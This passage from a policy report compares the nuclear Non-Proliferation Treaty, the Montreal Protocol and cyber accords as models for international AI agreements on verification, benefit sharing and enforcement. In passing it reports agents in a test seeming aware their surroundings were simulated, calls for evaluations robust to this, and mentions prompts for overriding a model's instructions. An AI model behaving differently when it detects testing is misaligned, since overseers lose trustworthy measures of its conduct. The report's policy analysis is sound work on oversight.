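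Thurnherr briefly mentions a less obvious drawback of sharing. If every institute adopts the same methods, they will all overlook the same problems. For example, a judge model that was too lenient in Japanese would skew the results of every government that used it.

### What rivals could study together

American researchers already write more AI papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They warn that joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They then examine four kinds of research.

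| Research | What rivals could share fairly safely | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival hides a flaw in the method |
| Protocols | Definitions of incidents, safety procedures, standards for protecting model weights | Governments turn the standards to their own advantage |
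| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A rival misuses shared computers to build more capable AI |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false statements | Methods for measuring a dangerous ability help a rival develop it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. A method for confirming a developer's claim about computing power need not improve anyone's models, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. To guard against hidden flaws in verification methods, they suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Such methods would also be useful for a treaty limiting frontier AI.

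Evaluations are riskier because measuring what a model can do involves getting it to perform at its best. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. Developers could use the same technique to make better products.

Bucknall and colleagues' assessment is cautious and qualitative. They did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of research, so the safest area may not be the most valuable. The network has concentrated on evaluations and infrastructure, the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder for rivals to cooperate on. Its members could do this partly because they trust each other and partly because they chose models and topics that revealed few secrets.

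It would be reasonable to repeat the ten-language test with China. The test used models that anyone can download, none of its five kinds of harm concerned political speech, and Chinese graders could help with Mandarin and Cantonese. Each side could run the models separately and compare results before discussing them. The two governments would still have to leave out the prompts about overriding a model's instructions, or handle them separately, because those prompts could show an attacker what works.

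### What scientists have agreed, and what governments did

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest attempt to give governments the same evidence. Britain led the work, and scientists under the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in May 2024. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the EU and the United Nations, which now has its own scientific panel. The report reviews existing research, so a government could contribute without revealing anything new or accepting any limits.

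The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, who can propose more than government officials can because they do not speak for their governments. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, they identified verification as an area for joint research.

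A third effort, the Singapore Consensus, covers what researchers should study next. Its 2026 edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff from the British, EU, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed, but the contributor list includes nobody from the American one.

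The contributors agreed on research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Several priorities address weaknesses in the institutes' tests. For example, the contributors want evaluations that still work when a model realises it is being tested. In the 2025 agent exercise, graders had found a few cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. The consensus also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and clear red lines for loss of control.

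Bengio and colleagues argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property. They urged the leaders of the major AI powers, who were due to meet later in 2026, to agree to share information and research. But the consensus is explicitly not a policy document, and scientists who agree that a question deserves study may still disagree about the answer and about what a government should give up because of it.

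Governments have acted on a small part of this advice. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI came up at both the United Nations General Assembly and the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026. The incident channel announced that month resembles what the scientists had asked for, but they may not have caused it, since Washington had its own worries about cyberattacks. Washington and Beijing have announced no joint research programme.

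Companies have trouble cooperating on testing too. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that earlier in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. The companies did not conclude the deal, even though both are based in the same country and the models were already on sale.

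## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposals to share AI's benefits

The AI institutes' joint tests required little of participating governments. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together during the Cold War, requires most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, members are entitled to help with civil nuclear technology. Several proposals for AI copy this exchange by offering states access to AI, or a share of its profits, if they accept safety rules.

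### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the five powers that later wrote the joint nuclear glossary qualify.

Under Article I, these five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those other members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their civil nuclear material. It also bars every member from exporting such material, or equipment for producing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the IAEA can inspect the material. Article IV recognises a right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment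 and knowledge. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, but nothing came of the idea and the benefit proved worthless.

Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. For the nuclear powers, this duty to negotiate is much weaker than what the non-nuclear states promise, which is to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. According to Scheinman (2021), some members see the slow progress on disarmament as bad faith, while others blame relations between the major powers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

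The treaty's English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts have equal authority, although the People's Republic of China joined only in 1992. The most persistent dispute about the wording is whether the right to nuclear energy includes a right to enrich uranium, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

### Why Washington and Moscow wanted it

Both superpowers expected to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb the next year. Moscow worried most about West Germany. Washington had proposed a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several allies, including West Germany, and Moscow refused any treaty that allowed it. The two governments eventually reached a compromise that made Article I of the treaty possible. The United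 States dropped the fleet, and the Soviet Union tolerated the American weapons already in Europe, which stayed under American control.

The treaty did not require either superpower to give up any weapons. Other states made most of the sacrifice, and each superpower had influence over the allies that depended on it for protection. An American ally that agreed not to build nuclear weapons could still rely on American ones to deter an attack. When South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb in the 1970s, Washington cast doubt on its continued support for them. Both backed down, though Taiwan tried again and stopped only in 1988.

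States outside the alliances got weaker promises. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads left on its territory and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state. In return it received Russian fuel for its power reactors, American money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine had already used the fuel by then, but the promise it needed most, that Russia would respect its borders, still depended on the Russian government's intentions twenty years later. A state that gave up frontier AI in return for protection against AI-enabled attacks would run a similar risk.

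Washington and Beijing also share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, the "nonstate actors" in Bessent's proposed protocol. But the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals when they agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas China is still trying to catch up in AI. It would be harder to persuade Beijing to preserve the current ranking than it was to persuade Moscow.

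### Whether the treaty changed behaviour

Counting North Korea, 191 states have joined the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never have. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

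The treaty has a good record, but states that badly wanted nuclear weapons could stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. Several others gave up their programmes before they joined, so membership was a way to prove a decision they had already made. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons and then joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil ended their rival programmes and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other, but Argentina joined only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Libya, by contrast, ran a secret weapons programme as a member. It gave the programme up in 2003, after years of sanctions and shortly after Western governments had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts.

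North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 hoping to get Soviet power reactors, which never arrived. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by 1992. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for American fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. The deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The main reward was always years away, so North Korea had little to lose by cheating.

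The treaty's effect is hard to measure statistically because governments choose whether to join. Suppose 20 out of 100 states want nuclear weapons. The other 80 all join the treaty, as do 10 of the 20, and joining changes no state's plans. All 10 non-members then pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 10 of the 90 members, or 11 percent. Members seem nine times less likely to pursue them, even though the treaty had no effect.

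CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It considers a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt to deal with self-selection. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. They put the annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

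A factor the two researchers failed to measure would need to have quite a large effect to reverse this result. The obvious candidate is how much a government wants nuclear weapons, which governments take care to hide. The treaty probably did restrain some of its members, but the sixfold difference is too uncertain to forecast the effect of an AI agreement.

### Whether civil help spreads the bomb

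Article IV rests on the assumption that states can share civil nuclear technology without spreading weapons. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested this with more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

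Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation explained which countries received civilian nuclear assistance. Suppliers' aims included better relations with allies, less influence for adversaries and favourable access to oil, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). Kroenig's own research emphasises a narrower category, sensitive assistance, such as help building plants that make bomb material. Miller replies more broadly that between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited nuclear power reactors and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that did pursue them after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and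 scholars disagree about whether it wanted a bomb.

Miller gives two reasons why an energy programme can discourage a government from seeking nuclear weapons. It draws attention, because the country has to buy equipment abroad and intelligence agencies have reactors and scientists to watch. It also makes sanctions more damaging. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country caught seeking weapons could lose its fuel and therefore part of its electricity supply.

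The two findings conflict less than they first appear to, partly because Fuhrmann counts all kinds of civil nuclear help, while Miller counts only power reactors. Miller's measure leaves out India's Canadian reactor and the one that France helped Israel build in secret, because neither produced electricity. The rules also became stricter over time. In the 1970s Washington wholly or partly blocked sales of technology for enrichment or reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear sites, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. Civil help seems to be safest when the recipient depends on a continuing foreign supply and cannot make bomb material itself.

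### Inspections after Iraq

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material a state had declared was still where it should be. They measured it, compared the results with the state's records, and used seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aimed to detect whether enough material for one bomb had gone missing, an amount the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A state with a separate, secret supply could pass these checks.

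Iraq, a member of the treaty, took this route. After Israel bombed one of Iraq's reactors in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired the technology to enrich uranium. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. But Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work. Inspectors discovered the programme after the war, when Iraq's defeat gave them far greater powers. Iraq had done some of the work at a site that the IAEA visited regularly.

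The agency then began to look for activity that states had not declared. Inspectors wiped surfaces to collect tiny particles that can reveal enrichment, and analysts studied satellite images and intelligence from governments. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model for an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that supplements a state's existing inspections. A state that accepts one must report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to more places, often with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long refused to.

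Better detection is not enough on its own. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists three things that help keep an agreement viable: the ability to detect a serious violation, timely detection, and the response. Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992 using the new particle tests, but other states never found a response that stopped it.

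Inspectors would find it harder to detect the copying of an AI model's weights than the diversion of plutonium, because copying leaves the original intact, whereas a store that has lost plutonium weighs less than it should. Chips would be easier to track than model weights, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checks on how foreign buyers use chips could replace some bans on exporting them to whole countries.

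### Exchanging AI's benefits for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies the nuclear bargain to AI. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about sharing civil nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the coalition, because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value in the AI chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems from non-members, partly through export controls.

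The states that stood to gain most from AI would provide the benefits, mainly to poorer members. A recipient could choose among cheap access to advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power for running them, training for its own experts, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software. Unlike under the NPT, the leading states would have to follow the same safety rules as everyone else. But each would enforce them on its own companies, and O'Keefe worries that governments would be lenient with national champions or with AI they developed themselves.

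*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines in more detail what states and companies could share with low- and middle-income countries. Any of these benefits could depend on joining and complying with a safety agreement, and some could also carry their own conditions.

| Benefit | Who could provide it | Possible condition on its use | Can the provider stop it? |
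|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power over the internet | Governments, cloud companies or an international pool | No training of high-risk models | Yes, at once |
| Chips | Governments, companies or donors | Controls inside the chip, which need more research | Only future deliveries |
| Access to models on company servers | AI companies, perhaps with public subsidies | Usage rules and safeguards | Yes, at once |
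| Downloadable models | Developers | Hard to enforce | No |
| Revenue | AI companies, or governments through taxes or a global fund | None needed | Only future payments |

Revenue is the most flexible benefit, but it may be the hardest to obtain. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Shareholders might object, and governments have a poor record of sharing revenue. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid.

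Scholefield and colleagues describe another option that appears in several proposals, a joint international laboratory that would pool members' money and talent. A state that left would lose its part in the laboratory's future work, though its scientists would take home what they had learned.

### Does access to AI spread dangerous capability?

The nuclear record suggests that the effect of sharing AI depends on what kind of help a state receives. Using a model on a company's servers resembles buying reactor fuel from abroad, because the user depends on continuing supply and the company can watch for misuse. Chips combined with training methods are closer to an enrichment plant, since they let a state build its own models. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government support useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing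 power. The larger suppliers of nuclear technology had much the same reason to sell fuel instead of enrichment plants.

Sharing AI differs from sharing nuclear power in two ways. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, whereas a power station cannot explode like a bomb. Access to a model can also let users copy some of its abilities through distillation, which requires only ordinary use of the model. Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing this. A member might therefore leave the agreement with some of the model's abilities, even if it never saw the weights.

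Sharing technology may also affect races between states. Dennis and colleagues warn that it could narrow the gap between the leading state and a laggard, tempting the laggard to compete. In Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all case, narrowing the gap does harm if a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, because a clear lead would have kept both states from racing. If a catastrophe is only twice as bad, narrowing the gap could help, because a clear laggard would race, while evenly matched states might both pause. Giving money is safer in this respect, provided the recipient doesn't spend it on chips, because it makes losing less painful without making the laggard more likely to win.

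Some useful help, such as digital infrastructure, carries little danger. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in 2023 only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors pay for this infrastructure now, without waiting for a larger bargain. Such aid is less useful for enforcing a treaty, because donors cannot take back a cable or a power line if the recipient later breaks the rules.

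### Can providers withdraw access?

A provider can shut off cloud computing or a hosted model in minutes, which makes both useful for enforcement but risky to depend on. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could let others build public services on its AI and then threaten to cut them off over an unrelated dispute. It could even restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions.

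In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's nuclear power station at Tarapur for 30 years. After passing a law in 1978, it insisted on inspections of all India's nuclear sites as a condition for further fuel. India considered this a breach of the agreement and refused. France took over the supply in 1982, so the United States had damaged its reputation as a supplier without getting the inspections. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at the urging of the United States, exempted India from their rule on full inspections, although it still had not joined the NPT. Access to fuel gives a state little reason to join the treaty if it can get the fuel without joining.

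The IAEA now owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which partly addresses states' fear of being cut off. It can sell this fuel to a member state that loses its normal supply, as long as the state is complying with inspections. An AI agreement could set up a similar reserve of computing power under international control. Members would then know that they could lose access only by breaching the agreement, not by quarrelling with Washington or Beijing.

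### Do free models weaken the offer?

AI developers often publish their models for anyone to copy, which no company ever did with a working nuclear reactor. By late 2026 the best free models, mostly Chinese, were only months behind the leading American systems. Dennis and colleagues list the availability of such models among their main doubts about benefit sharing, because a state has little reason to accept conditions for something it can download.

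Suppose that a state gains 10 units from access to the best models and loses 3 by complying with the safety rules. If it would otherwise have no advanced AI, it gains 7 overall by joining. If free models already provide 8 of the 10 units, access adds only 2, which is less than the 3 lost to compliance, so the state stays out. With these numbers, the state rejects the offer once free models provide more than 70 percent of the best models' value.

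Free models weaken some parts of the offer more than others. Money keeps its value, and so does reserved computing power, because free models still need chips and electricity to run. Early access to a model that a company has withheld for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, could also be very valuable to member governments that want to repair their software before attackers find the flaws. But that benefit would last only until a free model caught up, and providing it would require sharing the kind of model that is most dangerous if misused.

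China and the United States already compete to offer AI to other countries, and O'Keefe accepts that a Chinese alternative with fewer conditions could draw states away from the plan. If China also succeeds in making its own advanced chips, O'Keefe expects this to seriously weaken the plan unless China joins. The NPT largely avoided this problem because Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and attached conditions to their exports.

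The closest equivalent in AI would be a version of Article I in which the United States and China each promised not to publish models above an agreed level of danger. Both would benefit, since terrorists could use a published model against either country. China would give up more, because its companies rely much more on releasing models for free to win users abroad. Giving poorer countries access to AI would not make up for that loss, so Beijing would need a separate reason to agree.

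## The Montreal Protocol: trade penalties and payments

China was also reluctant to join the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. By then members had banned imports of the chemicals from states that had not joined and set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Every state has since ratified the protocol. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

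### What governments and companies expected to gain

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would reach the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Thinner ozone means more skin cancer and cataracts. The United States, which used nearly half the world's CFCs, banned them in most aerosols in 1978. European governments considered the science speculative, and Britain was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over the Antarctic had fallen by 40 percent since 1957, which transformed the politics of the negotiations.

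*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) attributes American support for a treaty largely to the country's own costs and benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated these as follows, in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
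| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, acting alone would have repaid the United States 65 times over, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma and had no reason to cheat. But other countries' growing use of CFCs would have cancelled out almost all the effect on the ozone layer by 2100, so the United States needed a treaty to restrain them.

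The estimate rests on a forecast of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, which nobody could make with confidence. Sunstein accepts that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the president's economic advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and their study helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration.

Industry changed sides at about the same time. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dismissed the ozone theory in the 1970s but supported an international freeze on emissions in 1986. Sunstein thinks the company probably cared about its reputation, made little money from CFCs and expected to beat foreign companies in the market for substitutes. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*,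 points out that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make their replacements, so the treaty gave them new markets to replace the ones it closed. ICI eventually saw this opportunity too, and in 1990 the Europeans pressed for a complete phase-out.

### Terms for different kinds of state

At Montreal in September 1987, the Americans wanted a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on halving CFC use by the late 1990s. The Soviet Union's five-year plan included new CFC factories, so the treaty let countries finish certain plants already under construction.

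India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. Developing countries therefore got ten extra years before they had to make cuts, and could increase their use up to a ceiling in the meantime.

Differences in language and law caused little trouble. The treaty identifies each chemical by its formula, which is the same in Chinese and English. It limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Because imports count, a country could not meet its target by closing its own factories and buying CFCs abroad. Each government chooses how to meet its limit. The United States used tradable allowances and a tax, while China gave its factories quotas.

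### How the trade ban changed the choice

From 1 January 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* also provides for a ban on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. According to Barrett, experts judged that this was not feasible, and members never adopted it.

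Barrett argues that the threat of a trade ban was credible because of "leakage", the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Punishing another country usually harms the country doing it too, but a member that shut out a non-party's CFCs also protected its own companies from a competitor that faced no limits.

The trade ban made each country's best choice depend on how many others had joined. This example puts invented numbers into Barrett's model, whose formulas appear in course slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). Ten identical countries trade with each other, and each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side. Giving up CFCs costs a country 3 more than it gains from its own restraint. Without a trade ban, every country does better by staying out, whatever the others do. With a ban, a country loses its trade with whichever group it doesn't join.

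| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 | Stay out |
| 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | Either |
| 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 | Join |
| 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 9 | Join |

The tipping point is six members. Once seven countries have joined, the other three want to join too, and nobody wants to leave. Below six, the same ban discourages countries from joining, because a country that joins cuts itself off from most of its trading partners. Five countries that formed the treaty on their own would soon abandon it, since each would lose 8 by staying and only 4 by leaving. If a fund covered the whole cost of 3, five members would be enough to make the rest want to join.

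To avoid starting with too small a group, the protocol's drafters required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption before the treaty could take effect. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to nonmembers shrank as more countries joined. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough.

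This method can't make every agreement work. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared goal produces at best a coordination game, in which both everyone joining and everyone staying out are stable results.

### The Multilateral Fund

Members agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' added costs of complying, including new factory equipment and training for refrigerator technicians and customs officers. The first three-year budget was $160 million and would rise to $240 million if China and India joined, so both could see that joining would bring in new money.

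It is hard to tell whether China and India joined because of the payments or the trade ban, since both were in place when they joined. The payments made the treaty easier to defend at home, and donors got something in return. In 1999, for example, the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages. By June 2026 the Fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

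Payments also helped when a powerful member broke the rules. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

Donors can become less generous once everyone has joined. In 2016 members extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that experts estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was nearly $1 billion. The Secretariat calls the new sum adequate, but a developing country that disagreed would have little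 leverage, because leaving the protocol would expose it to the trade ban.

### The CFC-11 scandal

Members had agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010. Reported production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, had already fallen almost to zero. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA announced that emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Someone was apparently making it again. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers using it.

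*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations at these stations jumped whenever polluted air passed over, and the jumps grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such change, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers used weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from, and found that annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

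The Chinese government inspected foam companies across the country and closed illegal production sites. Measurements showed that by 2019 eastern China's CFC-11 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a company that had used CFC-11. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting fall in emissions of another CFC, CFC-12.

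Scientists could detect the violation without entering a Chinese factory or asking Beijing's permission, because the gas blew across the border. Official production figures had not revealed the violation. The measurements also showed other governments that China's crackdown had worked, so Beijing got more credit than a promise alone would have earned.

The method had weaknesses. Six years passed between the start of the rise and its announcement. The air samples could not show which companies were responsible. Much of the new CFC-11 was probably still trapped in foam and will leak out for decades. Rigby and colleagues could not trace the rest of the global increase because large parts of the world have too few monitoring stations.

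Measurements show that emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are higher than countries report. Members discussed these emissions in November 2026 and asked for more analysis, but they could not agree on new monitoring stations, partly because they disagreed over the arrangements for host countries.

### Conditions for AI

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several reasons why ozone was unusually manageable: the harm was easy to picture, scientists agreed on its cause, reasonable substitutes existed, and most countries expected to gain more than they lost. AI security is harder in each of these respects.

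Countries could give up CFCs and still make refrigerators, but a country that gave up frontier AI would have no substitute for a military or commercial lead over its rivals. Smaller or more specialised models could do only some of the work. Few AI companies could expect to profit from restraint as DuPont did, except a company whose lead the limits protected. Beijing already suspects that American safety proposals are meant to preserve such a lead, much as the Europeans suspected DuPont's motives.

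Compensation would also be harder to arrange. The Multilateral Fund can calculate the cost of converting a factory, but nobody can reliably price giving up the chance to lead in AI. The Fund's total spending over 35 years would cover only a fraction of the cost of one of the largest AI data centres.

The trade ban is a more promising model for an AI agreement. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, as a few once made most CFCs, and customs officers can stop shipments of either. The agreement could restrict trade in chips more easily than trade in everything AI helps to produce, because products designed using AI would be as hard to police as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. It would still need enough founding members to start above the tipping point, which would be difficult if China led a rival group.

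A little-known clause in the Montreal Protocol lets members import from a non-party that obeys the limits and reports its data. Beijing's objections keep Taiwan out of United Nations treaties, but Taiwan still phased out CFCs on the rich countries' schedule. A similar clause could be very useful in an AI agreement, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and barring imports from it as a non-party would cut members off from their main supplier.

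Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could give negotiators a measure that, like a chemical formula, means the same thing in every country. But negotiators would have to keep revising any limit on it. A molecule of CFC-11 does the same damage every year, while the same amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve.

Governments also have less time to act on AI than they had on ozone. In 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, they signed a convention that committed them to research on the ozone layer but set no limits on emissions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats this two-stage approach as a partial model for AI. But ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential, so Finke would impose limits first and use the following years to decide when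 to relax them.

A hidden AI model leaves no trace in the air. Satellites can spot a large data centre and the power lines that feed it, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Even a method as good as the air stations would be too slow if it took six years to reveal a violation.

The CFC-11 case was also easier to resolve because the offenders were mostly obscure companies breaking Chinese law, and Beijing lost little by closing them. If the offender were one of China's or America's leading AI developers, its government might prefer to protect it.

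## Cyber agreements between different legal systems

Scientists traced the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, and the Chinese government could close the factories without admitting wrongdoing. Hackers are harder to trace, and they may work for the government that should stop them. Even so, the United States and China agreed in 2015 that neither would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Two wider treaties, the Budapest Convention of 2001 and the United Nations (UN) Convention against Cybercrime of 2024, mostly concern ordinary criminals, whom governments have more reason to pursue together.

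### The Obama–Xi accord of 2015

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with this kind of commercial espionage. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and by the end of August newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing some against Chinese companies and individuals. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, reports that Obama said a week before Xi Jinping's state visit that the measures would show Beijing how serious the dispute was. He warned that hacking would put "significant strains" on the relationship if the two countries did not resolve it.

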